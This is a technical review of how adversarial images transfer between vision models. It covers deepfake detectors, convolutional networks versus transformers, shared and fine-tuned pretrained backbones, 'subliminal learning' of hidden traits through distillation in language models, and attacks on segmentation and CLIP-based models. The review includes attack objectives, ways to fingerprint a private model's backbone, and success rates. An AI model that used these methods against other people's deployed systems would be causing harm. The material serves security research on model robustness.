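$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max\big\{m_s\big(T(x+\delta)\big) + \kappa,\; 0\big\}\Big]$$

where $m_s$ is the source's score for "manipulated", measured from its decision threshold, and $T$ is a random transformation. Each step averages over ten of them, which rotate the image by up to 3 degrees, shift it by up to 3% of its size (almost 7 pixels out of 224), rescale it slightly and add noise. The constant $\kappa$, set to 1, makes the attack push past the threshold by a margin.

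A detail that works only at one position relative to the filters helps under some transformations and hurts under others, so it tends to cancel in the average. The patterns that remain depend less on the network's exact layout. If they correspond to features that many networks learn from the same images, shared data should matter more and a shared backbone less, which matches the table.

Mamede and colleagues similarly suggest that a shared backbone produces similar sensitivities near each image, while shared data lead different architectures to similar features. They did not measure gradients or features, so this remains a conjecture. CW-EOT also differs from AutoAttack in its margin and optimisation method. Running CW-EOT without its random transformations would show how much they contribute.

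The ImageNet comparison does not contradict this, although its results varied little between attacks. Similarity scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98 across the eight models on which Hwang and colleagues compared them, and several attacks designed to transfer gave similar results. But those models shared their training data, so differences in data could not have a larger effect than differences in architecture, whichever attack the researchers chose.

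The benefit of a shared backbone therefore depends on the attack and on what else the two models share, so no single number measures the effect of architecture. Even with the same detectors, images and budget, the benefit was 22 points under one attack and 13 under the other.

The choice of source model also matters. Averaged over all sources, attacks on the detectors succeeded only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then excluded every source that had the target's backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's manipulated images, and counted an image as a success if an attack from any remaining source worked. The success rate was still 64.48%, and CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%. The 64.48% figure is an upper bound, since each image was attacked 60 or 80 times (two attacks from each of 30 or 40 sources), and a real attacker would have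 to test the attacks on the target to find out which one worked. The remaining sources could also share the target's pretraining and part of its data. Even so, a low average success rate is poor evidence that a model is safe from transferred attacks.

### Between convolutional networks and transformers

On ImageNet, the gap between broad types of architecture can be much wider than the 4 to 7 points among deepfake detectors. Wu and Luo attacked a ResNet-50 using a standard momentum-based gradient method with a budget of 8/255, and tested only images that were correctly classified before the attack. The resulting images fooled seven other convolutional networks 29% to 59% of the time, but four transformers only 6% to 8% of the time.

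Architecture family was a less reliable predictor of transfer in the same test. The images fooled ResNet-152, a deeper version of the source, 32% of the time, compared with 53% for VGG-19 and 59% for DenseNet121, which have different designs. ResNet-152 may be harder to fool from any source. Wu and Luo could have checked this by attacking it from a second network.

Transfer between the types may also depend on direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks from the transformer ViT-B/16 on the convolutional Inception-v3 succeed significantly more often than attacks in the opposite direction. Mamede and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions among the deepfake detectors with either attack, so the asymmetry may be specific to particular networks. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91% to 93% for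 every pair of transformers, while rates between convolutional networks varied widely and often differed by direction. Differences between transformers would be hard to detect at rates so close to the maximum.

Training can change these results as much as architecture does. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures, using a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Attacks from ordinary sources left adversarially trained targets with 48% accuracy, while attacks from adversarially trained sources left them with 13%. Ordinary targets were left with 33% and 27%, respectively. The adversarially trained sources were stronger both within and across the broad architecture types, though the test included only one transformer architecture as a source and one as a target. These results suggest that an adversarially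 trained teacher could be a better source of attacks on its student than an ordinary teacher, but the study included no distilled students.

The target's pretraining also matters. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), visible adversarial patches made on convolutional networks succeeded 40% of the time against a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and 66% of the time against its counterpart trained on the standard ImageNet.

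### Students with the teacher's architecture, and students without it

A student with exactly the same architecture as its teacher is likely to be vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial examples even if it learns nothing from the teacher. Among similarly trained ResNet-50s and ViT-S models, about two-thirds of attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random seed. Distillation could therefore add to the student's fooling rate only on the remaining third or so of the images. To measure that addition, the distilled student needs to be compared with one trained without the teacher from the same starting weights. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake the effect of a shared checkpoint for the effect of distillation.

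The baseline is harder to predict for a smaller student from the same family, as the ResNet-152 result shows, so researchers have to measure it for each pair of networks.

Attacks transfer less between convolutional networks and transformers to begin with, and distilling one into the other may not raise transfer much. Distilling a transformer into a ResNet18 barely changed the student's fooling rate, and the DeiT-S with a convolutional teacher still grouped with its own architecture. A developer who fears attacks built on a public teacher therefore has some reason to choose a student of a different type. For a transformer student, this need not reduce accuracy, since the best student that Hwang and colleagues trained had a convolutional teacher. But an attacker who suspects the change can build the attack on a public model of the student's type, or try several source models. If teacher and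 student also share pretraining data, an attack like CW-EOT may transfer between them even though their architectures differ.

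## What shared pretraining adds

Developers usually download a public pretrained vision backbone and fit it to their own task, so products from unrelated companies may contain the same network. If both developers leave the backbone frozen or nearly frozen, their models keep the same or nearly the same backbone weights, but if either trains the whole network further, the models share only their starting weights. Models built on separately pretrained backbones share at most the pretraining data and objective.

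People use "shared pretraining" for all three cases, but they help an attacker to very different degrees.

### Frozen backbones

A model can be written as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the public backbone and $g$ is the private head. An attacker who has only $f$ can look for an altered image $x'$ whose features match those of another image $x_t$. If $f(x') = f(x_t)$, then $g(f(x')) = g(f(x_t))$ for every head $g$. A small perturbation budget rarely allows an exact match, but an approximate one may be enough.

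Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, gave an early demonstration. They call the public model the teacher and the private one the student, but this isn't distillation, because the private model copies layers and doesn't imitate outputs. With $T_K(x)$ for the output of the public model's layer $K$, their attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert T_K(x') - T_K(x_t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

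The distance $d$ is DSSIM, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images and at most 1. The budget $P$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.01, small enough that the researchers could not see the changes. They attacked correctly classified test images from four tasks, with 1,000 attempts per task. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Task | Public model | Layers the developer retrained | Chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
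|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | last one | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | VGG16 | last one | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | last 6 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | all | 1.1 | 37.3 |

The attack worked far better on models that kept most of the public layers frozen. For traffic signs, it worked best when it matched features at layer 10, the last frozen layer. But the tasks also differ in their data and budgets, and some use different public models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The 100% for irises is weak evidence because that classifier was so sensitive to noise that nearly any perturbation changed its answer. The 95.9% is more convincing because noise would rarely produce one chosen identity out of 1,000.

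Sharing weights was not enough for an ordinary attack to transfer. When Wang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method to change the public model's answer, under 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the private models. The public and private models sort images into different classes, so changing the public model's answer need not change a private model's. The perturbations were probably also very small, since they didn't even disturb the iris classifier.

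An attacker also has to know which backbone the private model contains. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it when the developer had retrained only the last layer. For each candidate backbone, they made images whose final features were all close to zero. If the private model uses that backbone, its scores for these images are close to the last layer's bias terms, which are almost equal across classes. They measured how unequal the scores were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all scores are the same. Across seven private models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones. The method needed about ten images per candidate. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers had retrained more layers.

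### Attacks that need only the backbone

The success rates from 2018 come from tests on only four private models. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones on four image datasets, either retraining every weight or training only new final layers. They attacked each classifier with adversarial images made on other classifiers with the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons.

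They also tried an attack that uses no classifier. It runs PGD to push the image's features away from their original direction, by maximising

$$1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Arakelyan and colleagues report that this backbone attack was nearly as effective as white-box attacks, which use the target's own weights, and more effective than almost all the attacks built on other classifiers from the same backbone. This is probably because an attack built on a classifier concentrates on the features that classifier uses, while the backbone attack disturbs the features in general.

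Their comparison with query-based attacks is less informative. They allowed the rival method only ten queries per image, although they note that such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000. They also count every image the target misclassifies as a success, including any it would have got wrong without an attack, which may inflate the rates for weak backbones. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 98% to 99% for backbones pretrained to colour in black-and-white photographs, compared with 64% to 85% for the rest.

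A result from Arakelyan and colleagues suggests that an attacker who already has the backbone's weights gains little from learning the developer's training recipe. They conclude that knowing the weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the target, but their test doesn't quite show this. The attacker who knew "everything else" worked with classifiers fine-tuned from the same backbone, so it benefited from those weights too.

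Attacks on a backbone can reach well beyond classification. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, use almost the same objective, except that they first subtract the average feature vector $\mu$ of a set of training images:

$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(f(x') - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big)$$

Without this step, features that share a large component would look similar whatever the attack did. The researchers applied the attack to PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, using only its image encoder and not the much larger language model behind it. At 40 dB, an RMS change of about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 76.9% to 41.6%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but a model can get many of those right by guessing.

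### What fine-tuning changes

The flower result suggests that retraining the whole network removes much of the danger. Pulfer and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the amount of fine-tuning on a fixed task. They started from three transformers pretrained without labels. DINOv2 learned by matching its own outputs across different views of an image, MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and MSN by matching the features of partly hidden images to those of fuller views.

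They fine-tuned each backbone to classify ImageNet photographs, once by changing all the weights and once by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that share a dimension of only 8 here. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of the 589,824 that full fine-tuning would adjust. Pulfer and colleagues added such corrections only to some of the matrices in the attention layers.

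Both attacks were computed on the original public backbone. The feature attack used only the backbone, while the classification attack also used a head trained on ImageNet labels. The table gives accuracy under attack on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Backbone | Attack | Unchanged (%) | Low-rank fine-tuning (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Features | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
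| MAE | Features | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Features | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Classification | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Classification | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Classification | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

A backbone with low-rank corrections is almost as vulnerable to this kind of attack as the original backbone. The corrections restored at most ten points of accuracy, and at most one under the classification attack. After full fine-tuning, most of the adversarial images no longer fooled the model. The classification attack transferred much better here than the equivalent attack did for Wang and colleagues, probably because the source and target models here sorted images into the same classes.

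The 92.4% figure doesn't show exactly how much damage remained, because the comparison doesn't include the fine-tuned models' accuracy without an attack. The figure also applies to only one way of fine-tuning, on a dataset of more than a million images. A developer who trains briefly, or at a low learning rate on a few thousand images, will change the weights less and may keep more of the original model's weaknesses.

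This might explain a partial disagreement with Arakelyan and colleagues. They also found that attacks built on other classifiers lost much of their effect when the target's developer retrained every weight, but they report that the backbone attack still worked well. Their datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, so their fully tuned backbones may have stayed closer to the originals.

### Fragile without being easy to attack from the original

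A result from two years earlier seems to show the opposite. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned with ResNet-18s trained from scratch on the target dataset. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of their seven datasets. They built one of the datasets, Alphabet, from shifted and noisy letters. The attacks had a very small budget ($\varepsilon = 0.5$, presumably in brightness levels out of 255).

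| Dataset | From scratch: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 5.6 | 89.8 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 56.0 | 3.5 | 92.0 | 27.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 95.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Pretraining made the classifiers more accurate but far easier to fool with PGD. Retraining only the last layer made them even more vulnerable, with accuracy under attack falling to 8.2% on flowers and 0% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models did worse by every criterion, but under AutoAttack the flower classifier did better with pretraining, and the large gap on pets nearly disappeared. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples for the models trained from scratch. The evidence that pretraining makes models easier to fool is strongest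 for CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where the two kinds of model were equally accurate on clean images and the gap remained under AutoAttack.

Zhang's group computed these attacks on the fine-tuned model itself, whereas Pulfer's group computed theirs on the original, so a fine-tuned model can be this fragile and still resist attacks built on the public backbone. In the approximation derived earlier, an attack on a model's own weights raises its loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$, where $g$ is its input gradient. An attack built on another model raises it by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$. Full fine-tuning can lower $\cos\theta$ by turning the gradient away from the original's without shrinking it. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network may then be fairly safe from someone who has only the public backbone, but not from someone who obtains or copies the tuned weights.

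Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer by computing universal perturbations on the pretrained model, each a single pattern that works on most images, and adding them to images from the target tasks. The patterns clearly lowered the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned models and hardly affected those trained from scratch, so some of the pretrained model's weaknesses survive full fine-tuning. A pattern that has to work on most images can't depend much on the details around any one of them, so it may survive fine-tuning better than the perturbations that Pulfer's group computed image by image. The smaller target datasets may again have contributed.

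The test can't show whether the weaknesses came from the pretrained weights themselves or from the ImageNet data. Models trained from scratch on pets or flowers lack the ImageNet weights, but they also weren't trained on ImageNet images, so they couldn't have learned the non-robust features of that dataset. The missing control is a network pretrained on ImageNet from a different random seed and then fine-tuned in the same way.

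### Separately pretrained backbones

Pulfer and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of pretraining data alone. They tried attacks between 18 public transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet except the DINOv2 models, whose training set includes it. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern, which suggests that shared data are not enough to make most attacks transfer. It was more likely between models of different sizes from the same pretraining method, but even there it was inconsistent. The DINOv2 family is a special case because its smaller models are distilled from the largest.

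By contrast, shared pretraining added 9 to 21 points to transfer between the deepfake detectors, even though most pairs had different backbones and could share only data and objective. The perturbations there were up to three times as large in RMS terms, and the detectors all had the same narrow task. Two ResNet-50s that differ only in their seed share even more of their adversarial examples, about two-thirds, despite having no trained weights in common. Shared data and objective can therefore produce a lot of transfer when architecture and training also match. No two of Pulfer's 18 models differ only in their seed, so they don't test the conditions most favourable to transfer without shared weights.

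Adversarial examples are expected to transfer less well as models share less of their pretraining, and they do transfer less well with fully fine-tuned backbones than with frozen ones. It remains unclear whether they transfer better between a backbone and its fully fine-tuned version than between two separately pretrained backbones.

### Distillation from shared starting weights

A student with its teacher's architecture can also start from the same weights as the teacher did. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can make a student pick up traits that its training data don't appear to contain, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a language model that had been told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred mainly when both models were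 copies of the same original.

Cloud's group gave a theoretical explanation for a single small training step. Let $F(x, \theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small step of size $a$ that reduces its training loss $\ell$:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + a\,u, \qquad u = -\nabla \ell(\theta_0)$$

The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which need have nothing to do with the teacher's task. Its loss is

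$$D(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert F(x,\theta) - F(x,\theta_T) \big\rVert^2$$

Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. Because the teacher's step is small, it changed the outputs by about $a\,J(x)\,u$. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so this change is exactly the error it has to correct. One gradient step of size $b$ on $D$ therefore moves its weights by

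$$v = -b\,\nabla D(\theta_0) \approx ab\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\big]\, u$$

Taking the dot product with the teacher's step gives

$$u \cdot v \approx ab\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x)\,u \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the teacher's task changes by $\nabla \ell \cdot v = -u \cdot v$, so it falls unless the teacher's step had no effect on the teacher's outputs for any of the student's inputs, in which case it stays the same. The usual distillation loss, which matches probabilities, weights the terms in the average differently but leaves them all non-negative.

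The argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. If they don't, the student's error mostly reflects the difference between their starting points, and correcting it may not move the student in the direction the teacher moved. The argument also covers only one small step by each network, whereas real distillation takes thousands of steps.

### Many steps, and different starting weights

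In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (April 2026), Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect lasts through longer training. Their networks had ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits using only the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. It still classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly over 100 repetitions, compared with 10% by chance.

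At each step, the experiment compared the gradients of the imitation loss and the loss on digits with respect to the student's weights, not the input pixels. The cosine between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075. By comparison, random directions in a space of about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value, and the positive and negative values would cancel over time.

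When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each imitation step that also helped with digits, the student's digit accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small overlap causes the student to learn digits. The drop may be larger than the overlap's true effect, because they kept the steps that made the student worse at digits. A milder intervention, which held the student's outputs near their starting point early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

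*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) shows that a preference can sometimes pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights. The study used small language models from the Pythia family, with 160 million weights. Teachers with a preference for a certain animal generated number sequences, a filter removed any other text, and students trained on what remained. The researchers checked whether each student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The initial weights and the order of the pretraining data could vary separately, so the results distinguish degrees of sharing that vision studies usually mix.

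| What teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the data | 47 | 6.0 |
| The order of the data, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, far more students beat the controls than expected by chance. But the effect was much weaker than between copies of one pretrained model, and some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's language skills. Initial weights are evidently not always the most important thing for two models to share. In a second model family, OLMo, students that shared the teacher's pretraining data but not its initial weights picked up the preference at least as often (48%) as students that shared its initial weights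 but not its data (37%).

Tang and colleagues also trained students directly on the teacher's next-word probabilities, and in this setup copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the probabilities can include the animal's name even when the text doesn't mention it. When students learned only from the teacher's most likely words and the researchers removed animal names from the loss, hardly any of the preference passed from a Pythia with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. So some of the transfer between different models came directly from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. The number sequences also carried a simple signal in how often the teacher used each number. Sequences that reproduced only these frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect between copies of a Pythia model.

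In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why copies of one model transfer best. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations the same way. A different model represents cats along a different direction, so the traces in the numbers have little effect on it. Blank and colleagues also concluded that the effect needs adaptive optimisers, which scale the step for each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues later produced it with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate.

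### From learned traits to adversarial weaknesses

The theory and these experiments concern traits that a teacher has learned, such as reading digits or preferring an animal. None of the three studies tested its students on adversarially perturbed inputs, so any link to adversarial examples is an inference, and the theorem supports that inference less than it may seem to.

The guarantee covers only the loss that the teacher's step was reducing, and an ordinary teacher's fragility is a side effect of learning something else. Let $V(\theta)$ be some measure of fragility, such as the loss on a fixed set of adversarial images. The teacher's step changes it by $a\,\nabla V \cdot u$ and the student's by $ab\,\nabla V \cdot M u$, where $M$ is the average of $J^{\top} J$ over the student's inputs. The two changes can have opposite signs. For example, suppose there are two weights, with $u = (1, 1)$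 and $\nabla V = (2, -1)$, and the student's outputs on its inputs depend only on the second weight, so that $M$ keeps that component and deletes the other. The teacher then becomes more fragile, by $a$, while the student becomes less fragile, by $ab$.

The theorem applies more directly to an adversarially trained teacher, because that teacher is trained to reduce its loss under attack. If a student starts from the same weights and takes a small step toward imitating the teacher, its own loss under attack should not increase, to a first approximation, whatever images are used for the imitation. On this reading, the theory predicts inherited robustness better than inherited weakness.

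Shared starting weights can also make attacks transfer even when the student doesn't imitate the teacher. If both start from the same public checkpoint, both begin with its weaknesses, much as two students in the earlier linear example began with a weight that their training never changed. How many of those weaknesses remain should depend on how far further training moves each network's weights, as in the fine-tuning experiments. Sharing random starting weights probably matters less, since it didn't make the students that Stanton's group trained agree with their teacher more often on ordinary images.

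An experiment with four students could separate these effects. Two would start from the teacher's checkpoint and two from a separately pretrained one. In each pair, one student would learn from the teacher and the other from the true labels. If students only inherit weaknesses already in the checkpoint, the teacher's adversarial examples should fool both students that share its checkpoint more often than their counterparts in the other pair, and distillation should increase the fooling rate by about the same amount in each pair. If subliminal learning extends to adversarial weaknesses, distillation should increase the rate more in the pair that shares the teacher's checkpoint.

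## Attacks on segmentation, depth and detection models, and how they transfer

A classifier assigns one label to each image. A segmentation model labels every pixel, a depth model estimates a distance for every pixel, and an object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. An attack on any of these last three can succeed in one part of an image and fail in another, which affects how attackers compute it and how researchers measure its transfer.

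### One perturbation for every pixel

An attack on a segmentation model can use PGD as before, with the classification loss averaged over all $N$ pixels:

$$L(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(x+\delta)$$

The input gradient is then an average of $N$ gradients, one for each output pixel. These can conflict, since a change that makes the model mislabel the road may make it more confident in the correct label for the pavement beside it. They also differ in size. The derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to the score of its correct class is $p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that class. When that probability is 99%, the derivative is −0.01. Once the attack has pushed it down to 1%, the derivative is −0.99. Pixels that are already wrong therefore tend to dominate the gradient, and the attack uses much of its perturbation budget to increase their loss further.

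*Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. SegPGD, from 2022, changes the weights of correctly and incorrectly classified pixels as the attack proceeds. DAG, an older method, counts only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly.

A model's output at one pixel depends on a wide area of the image, so a perturbation in one place can change the output in another. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) perturbed only the surroundings of a cyclist or pedestrian in street scenes, and parts of the person still disappeared from the depth map.

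Context can also protect a model. A segmentation model that recognises a motorcycle can infer that the shape above it is a rider, even if an attack has disturbed the rider's pixels. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that their attack did more damage when they removed the background from the images. This fits the explanation, although models may also be more fragile on such unnatural images.

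### What mIoU and depth error measure

Segmentation researchers measure damage with mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that belong to it in both the model's prediction and the correct labeling, divided by the number that belong to it in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 80 showing road and 20 showing a car.

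| Model's errors | Correct pixels | Road IoU | Car IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 road pixels labelled as car | 90 | 70/80 | 20/30 | 77.1% |
| 10 car pixels labelled as road | 90 | 80/90 | 10/20 | 69.4% |
| All 20 car pixels labelled as road | 80 | 80/100 | 0/20 | 40.0% |

Ten wrong pixels lower the score by 23 points in one case and 31 in the other, because errors on a small class affect it more. In the last row, the car is missing from the prediction, but four-fifths of the pixels are still correct.

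For depth, a common measure is the root mean square error, RMSE. With $\hat d_i$ for the predicted distance at pixel $i$ and $d_i$ for the true one,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat d_i - d_i\big)^2}$$

An attack does more damage the more it raises RMSE or lowers mIoU. An RMSE of 0.3 metres can mean that the depth of every pixel is off by 0.3 metres, or that one pixel in a hundred is off by 3 metres and the rest are correct.

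Neither measure can be compared directly with a classifier's fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label the attack changes. An attack that lowers mIoU by 30 points may have ruined the predictions for some images and left the rest intact, or it may have spoiled part of the prediction for every image. Counting each image in which any pixel's prediction changed would not help, because nearly every image would count.

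A model's score on clean images also limits how successful an attack can appear. Song and colleagues report an "attack success rate", defined as the number of mIoU points lost. Their weakest model, an older design called FCN with a small MobileNet backbone, scores 53.0 on clean images, so its rate can't exceed 53% even if the attack destroys the whole output. Dividing the points lost by the clean score makes models easier to compare, but the result is still not the share of images fooled.

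### The backbone matters more than the head

*Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) challenged earlier evidence suggesting that adversarial examples for segmentation hardly transfer between different networks. The experiments used a perturbation budget of 0.03, about 8/255, on PASCAL VOC (photographs with 20 kinds of object) and Cityscapes (street scenes).

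On VOC, they built attacks on PSPNet, a segmentation model that pools context at several scales, with a ResNet50 backbone. The attacks lowered PSPNet's mIoU to 5.1. They were almost as effective against DeepLabV3, a different segmentation model that also had a ResNet50 backbone, lowering its mIoU from 78.2 to 6.6. Against a DeepLabV3 with the deeper ResNet101 backbone, the attacks were weaker, lowering mIoU from 80.6 to 39.0.

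*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests ordinary PGD attacks between all four combinations of these two designs and two backbones, so its published figures can be used to separate the effect of the backbone from that of the head. The table gives averages calculated from those figures. Without an attack, the four models average 79.1.

| What source and target share | Mean mIoU under attack |
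|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 3.7 |
| Type of backbone, but not type of head | 4.8 |
| Type of head, but not type of backbone | 33.3 |
| Neither | 33.4 |

The attack was nearly as strong as a direct one when the models shared a type of backbone, and sharing a type of head made no difference. The backbone's effect may again come from more than architecture. Developers usually start segmentation models from an ImageNet classifier, so the two ResNet50s may have begun with the same weights. All four models also learned from the same task data.

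Even the pairs with different backbones lost well over half their score, yet in 2023 He and colleagues still described standard attacks as failing to transfer. They reported that DAG transferred well only when source and target were the same network trained on different data. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as failure. A model whose score drops from 79 to 33 is badly damaged but still outlines many objects correctly, whereas a direct attack leaves almost nothing correct.

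Attacks also depend on the scale of the image, even when the model stays the same. Gu and colleagues' attack left PSPNet with an mIoU of 2.2 at the original size, but 56.1 when they shrank the attacked images to three-quarters of that size. To make the attack less dependent on scale, they resized the image by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. The mIoU of the DeepLabV3 with ResNet101 then fell to 18.6, compared with 39.0 without the resizing. As with the deepfake detectors, random transformations during the attack helped it transfer to models with a different backbone.

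Transfer also depended on the number of attack steps. Ordinary attacks on models with ResNet backbones transferred best after about five steps and less well after that, probably because they overfitted to the source model. Attacks on an FCN with a VGG backbone still worked on other models after 10,000 steps. A study that uses one fixed number of steps may therefore underestimate transfer from some source models.

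Attacks on a PSPNet transferred less well to transformers than to another PSPNet. Jia and colleagues attacked a PSPNet with ResNet50 using a momentum-based method, which averages the gradient over several steps. On VOC, a PSPNet with ResNet101 lost 62% of its clean mIoU, compared with 44% for Segformer and 31% for Segmenter, which are both transformers. The order is the same for ImageNet classifiers, but these drops in mIoU don't show whether transfer between architecture types is stronger or weaker in segmentation than in classification.

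### SegTrans and the newer segmentation attacks

Song and colleagues designed *SegTrans* to stop an attack from relying on context. They divide the image into 16 cells, keep one random rectangle in each, and black out the rest. Each attack step combines the gradients from five masked copies. The perturbation then has to work on small pieces of the image, without relying on how the source model combines them.

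They tested four segmentation designs, each with a MobileNet, ResNet50 or ResNet101 backbone, at a budget of 8/255. The table averages their results on VOC, excluding attacks on the source model itself.

| Backbones of source and target | Clean mIoU | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 65.1 | 60.3 | 93% |
| ResNet50 and ResNet101 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 80% |
| MobileNet and either ResNet | 64.0 | 39.1 | 61% |

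The order was the same on Cityscapes. The head again mattered little. Among pairs with different backbones, those with the same head design lost 0.7 points more on VOC than those with different head designs.

*SegTrans*, the stronger attack, narrows the gap between backbones but doesn't remove it. Both attacks limit the change in any pixel value to 8/255, but *SegTrans* uses more of that budget. Its RMS change is more than twice as large as that of ordinary PGD on VOC, and its images have an average PSNR of about 30.6 dB, compared with about 37.7 dB for PGD.

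That difference in perturbation size may account for part of the gain. When the source was an FCN with ResNet50 and the target was DeepLabV3+ (a later version of DeepLabV3) with ResNet101, PGD removed 37.9 of the target's 75.6 points and *SegTrans* removed 62.6. A momentum-based attack, whose perturbations were almost as large as those of *SegTrans* at 32.2 dB, removed 51.1. Size alone is not enough, however, because when Song and colleagues computed the perturbation from a completely black image, it removed only 2.8 points, about the same as random noise.

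None of these segmentation models was distilled from another, yet attacks between models with the same type of backbone already reduce the score to nearly zero. Researchers would need a smaller perturbation budget to measure how much distillation adds to transfer between such models.

### CLIP and the dense models built on it

Segmentation models with the same backbone also perform the same task. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that share a pretrained backbone but produce different outputs. CLIP matches whole images to captions. DenseCLIP fine-tunes CLIP's image network, here to detect objects, while ZegCLIP adapts CLIP to segmentation.

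The researchers attacked versions of CLIP and DenseCLIP with ResNet50 backbones, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how accurately a detector finds objects, names them and places their boxes. For CLIP, they measured how often the top-ranked caption was correct.

| Attack computed on | DenseCLIP's mAP | CLIP's top-caption accuracy (%) |
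|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1 |

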